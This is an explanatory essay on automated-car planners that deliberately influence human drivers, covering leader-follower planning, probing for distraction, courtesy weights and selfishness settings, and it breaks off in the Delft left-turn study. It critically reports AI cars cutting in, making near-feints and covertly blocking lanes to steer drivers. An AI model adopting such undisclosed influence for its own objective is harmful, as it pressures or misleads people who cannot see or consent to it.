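# Automated cars that influence human drivers, and what they suggest about acceptable influence by AI

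## How one vehicle influences another driver

In an automated vehicle, software does all the driving for at least part of a trip, whereas driver assistance requires a human to supervise it. Automated vehicles share the road with human drivers, which engineers call mixed traffic, and the way an automated vehicle moves can make those drivers brake, wait, turn or change lanes. Since about 2016, researchers have designed driving software to do this on purpose. This raises practical questions about safety and liability, and the more general question of how far an AI system may go in changing what people do for the sake of the objective its designers gave it.

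Merging into a full lane is the standard example of one vehicle influencing another driver. A car on a ramp finds no gap large enough to enter, so it edges towards the lane line and then slightly over it. The driver just behind sees it coming and brakes, which opens a gap. Had the driver held their speed, the car would have had to stop at the end of the ramp or hit someone. In *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, Sadigh notes that a car that starts moving into a lane slows the cars already there, so it is a mistake for engineers to model human drivers as moving obstacles.

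### Why predicting other drivers is not enough

The older way to program a car treats people that way. The software predicts where every other road user will go, then picks a path that stays clear of all of them. *Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Merging in Dense Traffic* (2019) describes a situation where this cannot work. Cars in the main lane move at about 5 metres per second, sometimes with less than 2 metres between them, and have priority over the car on the ramp. No car fits into a 2-metre gap, however good its predictions are, so it can merge only if somebody in the main lane yields. The simulated drivers range from people who make room to people who ignore the merging car altogether. *Driving in Dense Traffic with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that the only collision-free plan may be to stay where you are.

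Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem, and *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) analyses it for robots among pedestrians. One cause is uncertainty about each person's position, which grows the further ahead the software looks, until the possible positions cover the whole floor and no path seems safe. Trautman showed that a robot can also freeze when it predicts every person's path exactly. If people are walking towards it shoulder to shoulder and their paths are fixed, there is no way between them. People get through real crowds because each shifts a little for the other, and a planner that treats their paths as fixed leaves that out.

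Trautman then tested the idea with a robot in a university dining hall at peak hours, over 488 runs. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best version that modelled it. The evidence is old, and it concerns walkers, who give up almost nothing when they sidestep, while drivers give up rather more when they make room. Still, the geometry is the same when a car merges from a ramp.

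An automated car affects other drivers even if it is designed only to predict their movements and avoid them. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* that a car's movements change what other drivers do whether or not its software takes this into account, and that a car that stays out of everyone's way tends to drive defensively and be hard to interpret. Drivers' habits can also change over time. According to Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, people may start to drive aggressively around a car that always yields, and defensively around one that cuts in.

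### Side effects and deliberate influence

Influence here means a change in a person's behaviour that a system causes on purpose because the change serves the system's objective. In the merge, the car's plan depends on the other driver braking, and the software would have chosen a different plan if it had predicted no braking. If a car brakes for a cardboard box and the driver behind brakes too, the second driver's braking is a side effect, because it did nothing for the first car, which would have slowed the same way on an empty road.

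Sagheb and colleagues define influence formally. They start with a policy for the robot (a rule that turns its observations into actions) and a baseline policy for the human. A new robot policy is influential if it gives the robot a higher expected total reward than the old one and the human behaves differently from the baseline in response. In their example, an automated car's objective is to keep a human driver at a safe speed. The car initially plans to stay in the right lane while the driver speeds along in the left. It then merges in front of the driver, who slows down.

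Neither condition concerns the driver's welfare, so the influence might make the driver safer or only delay them. Taken literally, the conditions also leave out purpose. A car that swerved around a pothole and happened to benefit when a neighbouring driver braked would satisfy both. Sagheb and colleagues describe influence as intentional change, so they presumably mean to include purpose, but it is hard to say what purpose means in software.

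*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) offers a way to define intent without assuming that the software has a mind. A system has an incentive to change people if its actions can raise its reward by changing them. It has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects its objective. An incentive alone is weak evidence of intent, since a badly trained system may never act on it. One test the paper discusses is whether the system would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. The edging car passes this test because it would stop edging if its planner used a model in which drivers never brake.

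Carroll and colleagues also discuss how a designer might remove such incentives. One option is to have the system plan with a deliberately inaccurate model, in which its outputs have no effect on the person. The predict-and-avoid car plans with this kind of model, whether or not its designers intended it as a safeguard. The car has no incentive to push drivers, because in its model they do not respond to pushing, but the same inaccuracy can leave it stuck on the ramp.

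### Nudges and manipulation

Engineers use both of these words loosely. "Nudge" in its technical sense comes from the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. According to *A Review of Nudges* (Congiu and Moscati, 2022), they define a nudge as a change to the setting in which people choose that predictably alters their behaviour "without forbidding any options or significantly changing their economic incentives". It must also be "easy and cheap to avoid". In *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction*, Sunstein (2016) gives the example of a GPS, which recommends a route but doesn't penalize anyone who ignores it.

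A car edging into a lane fails that last condition. The other driver is still allowed to hold their speed, but doing so risks a collision. *Rethinking nudge* (Mongin and Cozic, 2018) argues that the condition must cover more than prices and incomes, because otherwise electroshock therapy would meet it. The paper also cites Thaler and Sunstein's own footnote, which says that any cognitive costs a nudge imposes must be low. The harm from a collision is not low. The term "nudge" fits better in *Nudging human drivers via implicit communication by automated vehicles* (Zgonnikov, Beckers and colleagues, 2024), which borrows it from Thaler and Sunstein to describe a brief change of speed by an oncoming car, because a driver waiting to turn across that car's path could keep waiting.

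Manipulation is harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) groups most definitions by whether they treat manipulation as bypassing reason, tricking people or pressuring them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., Google DeepMind, 2026) defines it as influencing decisions by deliberately circumventing or weakening a person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. The paper distinguishes manipulation from nudging, and from coercion, which forcibly restricts a person's options.

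For traffic, the most useful sense of "manipulation" is influence that works by misleading people or bypassing their judgement. A car that simply edges over to merge does neither, since the driver sees it, understands roughly where it is heading, and brakes because that is sensible. It would be manipulation if the car drifted towards the line with no plan to merge, just to make the driver drop back. Sagheb and colleagues use "manipulating" for any influence on human behaviour, so the word does not imply deceit in a robotics paper.

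Philosophers who define manipulation as pressure could reply that edging is manipulative too. It makes refusing harder, much as nagging does, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people commonly call nagging manipulative although it hides nothing. They have a point about what makes the manoeuvre uncomfortable, but "pressure" already names it. Keeping "manipulation" as a separate word helps distinguish whether a car is honest from how hard it makes refusing, since an honest car can still leave the driver little choice.

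Every car on the road affects the cars around it, but that does not by itself justify a car that influences other drivers deliberately, even if it does so well. The defence that it does resembles Sunstein's argument that some arrangement of people's choices is inevitable, since a menu has to list something first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers the general form of this argument with a story about a crowded subway car, where passengers cannot help bumping into one another. Jones, on the way to a job interview, uses this as cover to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Some bumping was bound to happen, but that does not excuse the bump Jones chose. The story does not show that all deliberate influence is wrong, since few people would mind if Jones deliberately bumped someone clear of the closing door.

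### Reward functions and leader-follower games

To influence a driver on purpose, the software has to compare outcomes and predict how the driver will react. It compares outcomes using a reward function, a formula that scores them by what a car or driver is trying to achieve. In Sagheb and colleagues' driving example, the car's score depends on how far it travels and how much distance it keeps from the human's car, and adjustable weights set the balance between speed and safety. Sadigh models the human driver similarly, with a weighted sum of features such as the distance to the lane boundaries and to other vehicles. The weights in that model come from data on how people drive in a simulator. The formula only has to predict what the driver does, even if it doesn't describe how the driver thinks.

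The planner assumes the driver will make a best response, the action that serves the driver best given what the car does. It takes a candidate manoeuvre, such as edging half a metre to the left, computes the driver's best response, and scores the resulting scene with the car's own reward function. It repeats this for other candidates and picks the one with the highest score. Game theorists call this a leader-follower game, or Stackelberg game: one party commits first and the other responds as suits it best. A Berkeley planner built this way in 2016 produced merges that slow human drivers down, though nobody had scripted them.

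The planner influences the driver without any separate instruction to do so, because its search scores a manoeuvre that makes the driver brake higher than one that leaves the car on the ramp. It relies on the driver to judge the situation correctly and act on that judgement, which is nearly the opposite of exploiting a bias.

The method's assumptions can fail. Sagheb and colleagues object that game-based planners of this type assume that the human's reward function is known or can be estimated in advance, and that people react the same way every time. The method also assumes that the car leads, but a driver who accelerates to close the gap takes the lead, and the car then has to respond.

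### Why the first to commit wins

The game of chicken shows what is at stake in going first. In the traditional version, two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. On the ramp, a car and a human driver converge on a space that fits only one of them, and each can go or yield. The payoffs below are invented for illustration. In each pair, the car's payoff comes first.

| | Driver yields | Driver goes |
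|---|---|---|
| Car yields | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| Car goes | +1, −1 | −1000, −1000 |

The car does best to yield if the driver goes, since losing 1 is better than losing 1000, and to go if the driver yields. The same is true for the driver in response to the car. There are therefore two stable outcomes, one where the car goes first and one where the driver does, and nothing in the table determines which one occurs. On real roads, right of way, the legal priority of one road user over another at a point of conflict, usually determines who goes first. At a ramp like the one described above, the driver in the lane has right of way.

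A visible commitment can overturn that. Once the car is halfway across the line and clearly unable to retreat, the top row of the table no longer applies, so the driver chooses between −1 and −1000, and brakes. The textbook example is a player who disables their own steering wheel before the race. Giving up an option wins the game, but only if the other player sees it happen. If the driver is looking at a phone and misses the commitment, the vehicles collide (the bottom right-hand corner of the table). They also collide if both commit at the same moment.

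A car that always yields has the opposite problem. The bottom row of the table no longer applies to it, and everyone can work this out. The other driver gets 0 for yielding and +1 for going, so the driver always goes and the car loses 1 each time.

People normally don't behave like this towards each other because they can't be sure the other driver will yield. Let *p* be the driver's estimate of the probability that the car will yield. Going is worth *p* − 1000(1 − *p*) on average, and yielding is worth −(1 − *p*), so going is the better choice only if *p* is above 0.999. Hardly anyone can be that sure about a stranger, but they might be that sure about a car widely known to be programmed for caution. The threshold also depends on how bad a collision would be. If the worst likely result is a scrape at walking pace, worth −10 instead of −1000, going is the better choice once *p* passes 0.9.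 This suggests that cautious cars will have the most trouble in slow, dense traffic. Researchers have run experiments to test whether people really exploit them.

### Questions to ask of a manoeuvre

Each cell of the table holds two numbers, and a planner that maximises the car's own reward bases its choice only on the left-hand one. The game predicts who will get through first. Judging whether they should requires asking questions about the manoeuvre that the game doesn't cover.

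- Who gains? The car's passengers, usually. Sometimes the influenced driver gains too, or the traffic behind.
- Who bears the cost, and compared with what? On one definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss, an action harms a person if they would have been better off overall without it. A driver who brakes for a merging car is worse off than if the ramp had been empty. Compared with a car that stops dead at the end of the ramp and then lurches out, they may be better off.
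- Does the signal match what the car then does? Edging followed by a merge is an accurate signal and a feint is not. Akbulut and colleagues count manipulation as a harm in the process itself, whatever the outcome, and by that standard a feint that costs the driver half a second is still objectionable.
- Can the driver refuse safely? Ignoring a GPS is free. Ignoring a car that is already halfway into the lane is not.
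- Can the driver tell what is happening? Carroll and colleagues point out that people cannot consent to influence they are unaware of, and may fail to resist it. A bumper is easy to see. That software chose the movement *because* it would make this driver brake is much harder to see.
- Who answers for harm? If the driver brakes for the merging car and a third vehicle runs into the back of them, the car that started it all may drive off without a scratch.

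## A planner that makes drivers brake, change lanes or go first

The Berkeley planner, which Sadigh and colleagues presented at a robotics conference in 2016, reduced the interaction between an automated car and a human driver to formulas that a computer could solve in close to real time. Sadigh's doctoral thesis, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), gives the derivations and statistics, and *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) extends the experiments. The results are old and all come from a simulator, but the formulas still show why another driver's braking is useful to the car and what an engineer would have to change to give that driver's interests some weight.

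### From two cars to one optimisation

The model starts with the state *x*, which is the position, heading and speed of both cars. At each step the software chooses the automated car's steering and acceleration, *c*, and the human driver chooses theirs, *h*. Together these determine the next state:

*x*(t + 1) = *f*(*x*(t), *c*(t), *h*(t))

The function *f* treats each car as a point that moves in the direction it faces. It leaves out chance, which is reasonable over a few seconds. The software plans a short, fixed number of steps ahead, so from here on *c* and *h* stand for whole sequences of controls. *A*(*x*, *c*, *h*) is the car's total reward over those steps, and *B*(*x*, *c*, *h*) is the driver's.

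Both totals depend on what both parties do, so this is a game. Solving it fully would mean finding an equilibrium, a pair of plans that neither side could improve on alone. Sadigh gives several reasons for not attempting this: the computation is prohibitive, people don't solve games in everyday tasks, and it isn't clear which equilibrium to pick if there are several. The planner uses a simpler model of the driver, who anticipates what the car is about to do, treats that as settled, and makes a best response:

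BR(*x*, *c*) = the *h* that maximises *B*(*x*, *c*, *h*)

The driver's reward at each step is Sadigh's weighted sum of features for speed, heading and distances. The penalty for being close to the automated car falls with distance, more slowly along that car's heading than across it. Sadigh used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, to fit the weights to recordings of one person driving in a simulator among automated cars on fixed routes. The fitted weights are those that make this person's driving most probable, assuming that the probability of a sequence *h* is proportional to exp *B*(*x*, *c*, *h*). Under this assumption, a driver usually does what scores well and sometimes does something slightly worse.

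The car's own problem is then:

planned *c* = the *c* that maximises *A*(*x*, *c*, BR(*x*, *c*))

The driver's controls are no longer a separate unknown. Engineers call such a system underactuated, meaning the software controls one part directly and the rest only through that part, as a lorry driver steers a trailer.

To improve a candidate plan, the software asks how the car's reward would change if it altered *c* slightly. There are two contributions:

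d*A*/d*c* = ∂*A*/∂*c* + (∂*A*/∂*h*) · (dBR/d*c*)

The first term is the direct effect of moving differently. The second is the effect that runs through the driver, and a planner that treats people as moving obstacles sets it to zero. The difficult part is dBR/d*c*, the change in the driver's best response, since BR is itself the result of an optimisation. Sadigh's solution uses the fact that at a best response the slope of *B* with respect to *h* is zero, and has to stay zero as *c* changes. Differentiating that condition gives:

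dBR/d*c* = −(∂²*B*/∂*h*²)⁻¹ · (∂²*B*/∂*h*∂*c*)

In an invented case with single numbers, the car is *c* over the lane line, the driver brakes with force *h*, and the driver's reward is *ch* − *h*². The first term is the relief that braking brings when the car is close, and the second is the discomfort of braking. The best *h* is *c*/2, so each extra unit of edging produces half a unit of braking, the same rate the formula gives. If the driver disliked braking twice as much, each extra unit of edging would produce a quarter of a unit of braking.

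The software carries out only the first step of its plan, observes what the driver actually did, and plans again.

### Three manoeuvres without a script

Sadigh and colleagues tried the planner in three situations. In the first, the two cars travel in adjacent lanes, and the automated car pulls in front of the human driver, who brakes. In the second, the automated car is ahead of the driver in the same lane and moves across two lanes, so the driver changes to the third lane. In the third, both cars are at a four-way stop. The automated car backs up slightly, and the driver goes first.

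Nobody programmed the car to reverse at intersections. A human driver would read the movement as "after you", but the model doesn't represent gestures. The car probably reverses because of the hill-shaped penalty around it, which extends into the intersection in front of it. Rolling back moves the penalty out of the driver's path, so crossing becomes the driver's best response.

However, Sadigh chose the aims of these manoeuvres for the user study, adding a term for the desired effect on the driver to the car's ordinary reward for speed and avoiding collisions. In the first scenario, the term penalised the square of the driver's speed. In the second, it rewarded the driver's being further left or further right. A car rewarded for slowing another driver will search for ways to do it, so only the method it found is surprising.

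Sadigh and colleagues also had the car simply try to reach its destination quickly. It merged behind the human driver when its planner treated the driver as a moving obstacle, but merged ahead and relied on the driver to brake when the planner modelled the driver's response. This result is more telling because the car's reward function included nothing about other people's speed.

The manoeuvres also differ in the options they leave the driver. A driver who refuses to brake for a car cutting in ahead risks a crash, while one behind a car straddling two lanes can stay there safely but slowly. At the intersection, the driver gains a few seconds by going first and can decline by waiting, which comes close to a nudge in Thaler and Sunstein's sense. The same algorithm produced all three manoeuvres, so we can tell little about whether a car's influence is acceptable from the fact that it uses this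 kind of planner.

### Ten drivers in a simulator

Sadigh tested the planner on ten people, two women and eight men, all with at least two years' driving experience. They used a steering wheel and pedals and saw the road from above. In each scenario, Sadigh compared the car with and without the added term.

The car's plans had large effects. Drivers went more slowly when the car planned to slow them (*F*(1, 160) = 228.54, *p* < 0.0001). They moved further left or right depending on which direction the car's reward favoured (*F*(2, 227) = 55.58, *p* < 0.0001), and more of them crossed the intersection first when the car planned for them to (χ²(1, 129) = 106.41, *p* < 0.0001). The large numbers in brackets reflect repeated measurements of the same ten people, so they are good evidence that these drivers responded but weaker evidence about drivers in general.

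Sadigh also plotted each real driver against a simulated one who followed the model perfectly. Real drivers moved in the predicted direction but not by the predicted amount. Predicting the direction is enough if the planner only has to get someone to slow down, but not if it has to open a gap of a certain size by a certain moment. The three tests measured speed, lane position and order of crossing, which the car was trying to change, but not whether the changes left drivers worse off.

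### Testing whether a driver is paying attention

One set of weights can't describe every driver. A driver looking at a phone may not brake at all, so merging in front of them would be a serious mistake. In *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) therefore had the car provoke a reaction from other drivers to find out what kind of driver each one was.

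The software keeps a belief, which is a probability for each driving style *s*. After every step it updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

new belief in *s* ∝ old belief in *s* × P(*h* | *x*, *c*, *s*)

A passive planner uses whatever the driver happens to do to update its belief about whether the driver is attentive or distracted. The active planner also earns a reward for reducing its uncertainty, measured as the fall in the entropy of that belief. Entropy is highest when the two are equally likely and zero when one is certain. The reward leads the planner to choose movements that attentive and distracted drivers would respond to very differently. On a highway, the car edged into the driver's lane or braked in front of a driver who was following it. At an intersection, it inched forward.

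Eight people aged 21 to 26 drove while either paying attention to the road or playing a game on a phone. Active probing identified both states better than passive observation in all three scenarios. Over the whole experiment, the software's average estimate of the probability that a driver was attentive was 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones. As it detected that a driver was distracted, the car returned to its own lane and braked less sharply, and at the intersection it stopped or even backed up.

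Telling distracted drivers from attentive ones is useful for safety, but braking in front of them as a test is risky because the distracted drivers it is meant to identify are the least likely to react in time. Sadigh reports in the thesis that the car's basic reward, which traded safety against reaching a goal, was insufficient in these experiments, and that the car sometimes came dangerously close to the human's vehicle or collided with it. The researchers had also built the distracted driver model by hand, lowering the weight on avoiding collisions in the attentive model, so the car was only distinguishing between two driving styles that they had defined in advance.

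Probing drivers also raises a question of honesty. The reward that Sadigh and colleagues describe for the highway test combines avoiding collisions with gaining information, so the car could drift towards the line without needing to change lanes. To the driver, this looks like the start of a merge. The car does this to learn something rather than to make the driver drop back, so it isn't quite a feint, but an attentive driver drops back anyway, for a merge that may never happen. Sadigh and colleagues note that they did not test whether people accept being probed, and that probing might make a defensive driver more aggressive.

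Probing can also help the driver. In one simulation from the thesis, the car tried to find out whether a driver beside it wanted to merge. It slowed and shifted away to make room, because a driver who wanted the space would then start to take it. The driver completed the merge sooner than with a passive car, although the car was not rewarded for helping.

### One merge, worked through

An automated car can merge ahead of a human driver or behind. Invented payoffs can show how the planner chooses between these options and the value of attention in that choice.

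| | Car | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| Car merges ahead, driver brakes | 10 | −4 |
| Car merges ahead, driver holds speed, crash | −100 | −100 |
| Car merges behind | 6 | 0 |

If the car merges ahead, the driver can brake and lose 4 or hold speed and lose 100, so the driver brakes. That leaves the car a choice between 10 and 6, and it merges ahead. The planner uses the driver's loss of 4 only to predict that the driver will brake.

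If the planner subtracts the driver's loss, multiplied by a courtesy weight λ, merging ahead scores 10 − 4λ and merging behind still scores 6. The car therefore merges ahead when λ is below 1 and behind when λ is above 1. In general, the car yields when λ exceeds the car's gain from going first divided by the driver's loss, which here is 4/4. If the driver lost only 1 by braking, λ would have to exceed 4.

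Suppose the driver is distracted with probability *q* and, if distracted, doesn't brake. Merging ahead then has an expected value of 10(1 − *q*) − 100*q* for the car, which exceeds 6 only if *q* is below about 3.6%. So even a car programmed with no courtesy will usually stay behind a driver who might be on the phone.

This explains why the car would probe. If one driver in ten is distracted, the car should merge behind everybody and get 6. If a probe could perfectly distinguish attentive drivers from distracted ones, the car would merge ahead of the attentive nine and behind the tenth, and average 9.6, a gain of 3.6. The attentive drivers would have lost nothing without the probe, but now each loses 4 because the car merges ahead of them. That is an average loss of 3.6 across all ten drivers, not counting any loss from the probe itself.

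### Putting a weight on the driver's inconvenience

A driver who is made to brake could fairly object that the planner serves only the car's owner. But its designers can put any aim in the reward function, including letting other people go first. Sadigh has also described this driving as more assertive, more efficient and, in many settings, safer, which would benefit people besides the passengers. Both points are reasonable, but the driver still has no assurance, because a company that sells cars to passengers will tend to write the passengers' aims into the reward.

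A better reply is to change the formula. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, observed that selfishness did little harm while cars simply kept out of people's way. Once planners could exploit people's reactions, cars began to "cut people off, or inch forward at intersections to go first". The planner already predicts the driver's costs in order to predict the driver's behaviour, so it has what it needs to take them into account. Sun and colleagues added a courtesy term, which works with costs instead of rewards:

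total cost = car's own cost + λ × max(0, driver's cost − driver's cost in the alternative)

The term measures inconvenience against an alternative, and the choice of alternative turns out to matter. Sun and colleagues considered three:

- The automated car is not on the road at all.
- The automated car is there only to help the driver.
- The automated car keeps doing what it was already doing.

When the automated car changes lanes in front of a driver who wants to keep their speed, all three alternatives lead to the same result, because in each of them the driver would have carried on undisturbed. The results differ when a human driver wants to turn right and the automated car is approaching from the left. If the alternative is an absent or helpful car, the driver could have turned at once, so the automated car would inconvenience them by going first, and the courteous car slows down. If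 the alternative is a car that keeps its speed, the driver would have had to wait anyway, so the courteous car adds no inconvenience by going first and drives on.

So a manufacturer could advertise a courteous car and still decide how much courtesy people get by choosing the baseline. None of the three baselines refers to right of way, which most drivers would probably appeal to if they felt wronged. A driver has a stronger complaint about losing a place they were legally entitled to than one they only hoped for.

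Sun and colleagues give two reasons for using a baseline instead of simply adding the driver's whole cost. One is that the car should not be penalised for costs it didn't cause. The other is that people mind losses more than they value gains, so the term penalises the car for making a driver worse off but doesn't reward it for making one better off. With the helpful-car baseline, though, the subtraction doesn't change which plan is best. No plan can leave the driver better off than a car devoted to helping them would, so the maximum with zero never takes effect, and the term is the driver's whole cost minus a number that the car's plan cannot change.

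In simulation, as λ rose, the car left a larger gap when it merged ahead of the driver, and the driver braked less. When the driver was going slightly faster, the courteous car merged behind. At an intersection, the selfish car turned left immediately and made an oncoming driver brake, while the courteous car waited.

In another simulation, the automated car had to use the oncoming lane to get round a blockage, while a human driver approached in that lane and another vehicle waited behind. With a high λ, the automated car backed up to block the vehicle behind it so that the oncoming driver could pass undisturbed. Sun and colleagues present this as collaborative behaviour, but concede that it may not be practical on real roads. The result also shows that the term protects only the people whom the designers include in it. The term did not cover the vehicle behind, and the car obstructed that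 vehicle for the oncoming driver's benefit.

Sun and colleagues then asked whether human drivers behave as if they had a courtesy term. They took 153 recorded lane changes from a California highway, fitted cost functions to 100 of them, and tested the results on the other 53. The version with a courtesy term reproduced the real paths more closely than the version without one, and left more room for the driver behind. This makes it plausible that people consider each other to some extent when they change lanes. It doesn't settle how courteous a car should be. Sun and colleagues say that λ is still hard to set and that copying human drivers may not give the right value.

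### Six levels of selfishness

Bansal, Cosgun and colleagues (2018), in *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging*, tested different weights on people. Two cars start side by side, and each has to move into the other's lane before the road ends, after 100 or 200 metres. The automated car maximises a joint reward:

joint reward = α × car's reward + (1 − α) × driver's reward

The selfishness factor α runs from 0, where only the human's goal counts, to 1, where only the automated car's does. Twenty-one people drove against the automated car at six settings, using a keyboard and viewing the road from above. The researchers did not tell them that software was driving the other car. The table gives the share of runs in which each car failed to reach its lane.

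| α | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver failed | 15.2% | 10.3% | 7.5% | 4.3% | 9.5% | 8.3% |
| Automated car failed | 52.2% | 10.3% | 7.5% | 2.1% | 6.3% | 6.7% |

Both did best at α = 0.6. Human drivers also completed the merge faster against that car than against the fully selfish one (*p* < 0.05). The six settings had only 325 recorded runs between them, so the gap between 4.3% and 8.3% is a handful of failures, and the results don't establish 0.6 as a precise optimum. The automated car gained nothing by being more selfish. Bansal and colleagues think this is because the planner at α = 1 predicts a driver who works towards the car's goal, which real drivers don't do.

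In their task, the other driver affects the car's reward only through collisions, so they argue that their planner and the Berkeley planner would choose the same plans. If they are right, the Berkeley planner can also produce selfish driving whenever its reward describes only the car's own goals.

People did worst against the car with α = 0, whose score counts only the other driver's interests, and rated it the least considerate of the six. Among the other five settings, more selfish cars were rated less considerate. The failures at α = 0 occur because, once the human has changed lanes, nothing the car does affects its score. It then picks at random among equally good plans, steers towards its lane and then away again, and often never gets there.

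The invented merge shows the same thing if we add a third option, worth 0 to both parties, in which the car stays where it is. With α = 0 the car compares only the driver's payoffs, so staying put ties with merging behind. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants saw the wavering car as irrational, and that people call a driver considerate only if they can see what that driver is trying to do. The questionnaire asked about consideration and safety but not rationality, so this is a conjecture, though a plausible one. Other drivers need a car to have visible aims of its own so that they can predict what it will do.

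### Estimating how much other drivers give way

So far the weight has been a setting in the car. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, estimated a similar weight for each human driver. They borrowed a measure from psychology called social value orientation, which describes how a person trades their own reward against somebody else's. It is an angle φ:

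utility = cos φ × own reward + sin φ × other's reward

At 0° a person is egoistic and counts only their own reward. At 45° they are prosocial and count both equally, and at 90° they are altruistic. At −45° they are competitive and count the other person's loss as a gain.

All three approaches describe the same trade-off, with λ = (1 − α)/α = tan φ, as long as the driver's loss is measured from an undisturbed baseline. The car's choice in the invented merge therefore changes at λ = 1, which is equivalent to α = 0.5 or φ = 45°. A car with α = 0.6, the best setting in Bansal and colleagues' study, has a λ of about 0.67 and would still merge ahead.

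Equal weights are impartial only if the two rewards are on the same scale. Inverse reinforcement learning shows how a driver trades speed against comfort, but not how much that driver's discomfort matters compared with a passenger's delay. Somebody has to decide that, and the decision is easy to overlook in all three formulas because it is built into the units of the rewards.

Schwarting and colleagues used software to infer φ from a driver's movement. It computes what an egoistic driver, a prosocial driver and so on would do next, then compares each prediction with what the driver does. They tested this on 92 real merges from a Los Angeles highway. Modeling the drivers as purely egoistic players in a game cut the error in predicted positions by about 5%, compared with a model that treats other cars as obstacles keeping to their lanes. Against the same baseline, using the single best φ for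 each driver cut the error by 18%, and updating φ continuously cut it by 25%. Merging drivers were more competitive than those who weren't merging.

They also dropped the fixed roles of leader and follower, since in much of traffic nobody can say in advance who leads. In their version, the driver and the car keep adjusting to each other until neither has a reason to change. This is the equilibrium that Sadigh had avoided computing. It also removes the advantage of a car that commits first and leaves other drivers to adapt.

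In one of the recorded merges, the driver in the main lane first refused to make room, then dropped back a few seconds later, and closed the gap again once the other car was in. The estimated angle moved from egoistic to prosocial and back. People's characters don't change that fast, so the angle seems to describe what a driver is doing at the moment more than the driver's personality, though it is still useful for prediction.

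Even with better predictions, designers must decide how the car should use them. In a simulated left turn, the automated car waited while two egoistic drivers went by, then turned in front of a third, altruistic one who slowed down. A sensible human would do the same, and the third driver had chosen to yield. But a car that can recognise altruistic drivers can also choose to cut in only on them. If many cars did that, the people who already give way most often would give way even more. Schwarting and colleagues suggest giving the car a prosocial angle of its own, which would limit this, though they also mention making it more competitive during merges.

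### Planners with a target speed or lane

The user study showed that a planner can aim for a particular change in someone's driving. Later planners did this for purposes beyond a single car's trip.

*Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) starts from the arrangement of vehicles across lanes that lets a road carry the most traffic, and designs rewards so that automated cars move human drivers towards it. To keep the computation manageable, each automated car considers its influence on one driver and treats everyone else's movements as fixed. The paper notes that optimising the car's reward can "implicitly *manipulate*" the human-driven car, using the word in the roboticists' broad sense. The benefit goes to traffic in general, which answers the complaint about serving the owner, though a driver who ends up in a different lane may still be worse off.

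In *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023), an automated car probes the driver behind it to learn how fast they want to go. A passive observer can't learn this, because a driver stuck behind a slower car travels at that car's speed even if they want to go faster. If the driver's preferred speed is above a set limit, 23 metres per second in the simulation, the automated car moves alongside the widest gap in the next lane and slows down to block the way. The driver then changes lanes into the gap.

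This is a mixed case. A driver who wants to go faster may be glad of the lane change, and the car has picked a spot where changing lanes is easy. But the car prompts the change by first making the driver's current lane worse, and the driver sees only a car that has slowed for no apparent reason. Somebody has also decided that drivers above a cut-off speed belong in another lane, and the car enforces that decision without telling them.

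### Chosen scenarios and unchecked drivers

In nearly all this work, the designers chose the situations in which they demonstrated their planner. Sadigh and colleagues used three for influence and three for probing, Bansal and colleagues used one, and Schwarting and colleagues used a merge and a left turn. Each situation has room for the manoeuvre and usually only one human driver who matters. Sadigh acknowledges that it isn't clear how to formulate the problem when several human drivers react to each other as well as to the car. The 2018 extension varied the starting positions and showed that the car's behaviour adapts to them. This partly addresses the concern about chosen situations, but the designers still chose the types of encounter.

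The driver models are a bigger weakness. The simulations often use the same model to predict the human driver and to simulate one, so the prediction cannot fail. Sadigh fitted the driver's reward to one person. Bansal and colleagues assumed the human had the same simple reward as the car. Sun and colleagues and Schwarting and colleagues used a better test, recorded traffic, but every driver in those recordings was responding to another human. Someone who recognises an automated car may treat it differently, especially if they expect it to give way.

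Defenders can point out that the software replans at every step, so the car relies on a wrong prediction only briefly. The ten drivers in the Berkeley study also responded in the intended direction, even though the car used a crude model based on someone else. This is a good defence while the car is still edging towards the line and can go back, but a weaker one once it is halfway across and the driver hasn't braked. For that situation, Sadigh's thesis offers a check that searches for human behaviour close to what the learned model predicts but that would lead to a collision. The check can show that a plan is fragile, provided the real driver is no further from the model than the search allows.

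A stricter test would repeatedly record how drivers respond to one particular movement by an automated car and compare the pattern with a model's predictions. The drivers' decision would have to be simple, such as whether to turn across the path of an oncoming car that briefly slows down, which the researchers in Delft studied.

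## Brief slowing that makes drivers turn in front of an automated car

A driver turning left across oncoming traffic usually doesn't have the right of way, and must either turn in front of the next oncoming car or wait for it to pass. Zgonnikov and colleagues, at Delft University of Technology, measured how drivers choose when that car is automated and briefly slows down. The car has priority and doesn't need to slow, but they reasoned that an undecided driver may dash across at the last moment, and that a small, early change of speed might help the driver decide sooner. Unlike the Berkeley planner, the car followed a script and didn't react to the driver.

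### Five ways to approach a junction

Nineteen people aged 22 to 28, sixteen of them men, drove in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. The researchers told them that the oncoming cars were fully autonomous. At each left turn, the driver stopped behind a truck, which then pulled away and revealed an empty automated car 80 metres away. The car was travelling at 17.8 or 14.5 metres per second, so its time-to-arrival (the time it would take to reach the point where the two paths cross at its current speed) was about 4.5 or 5.5 seconds.

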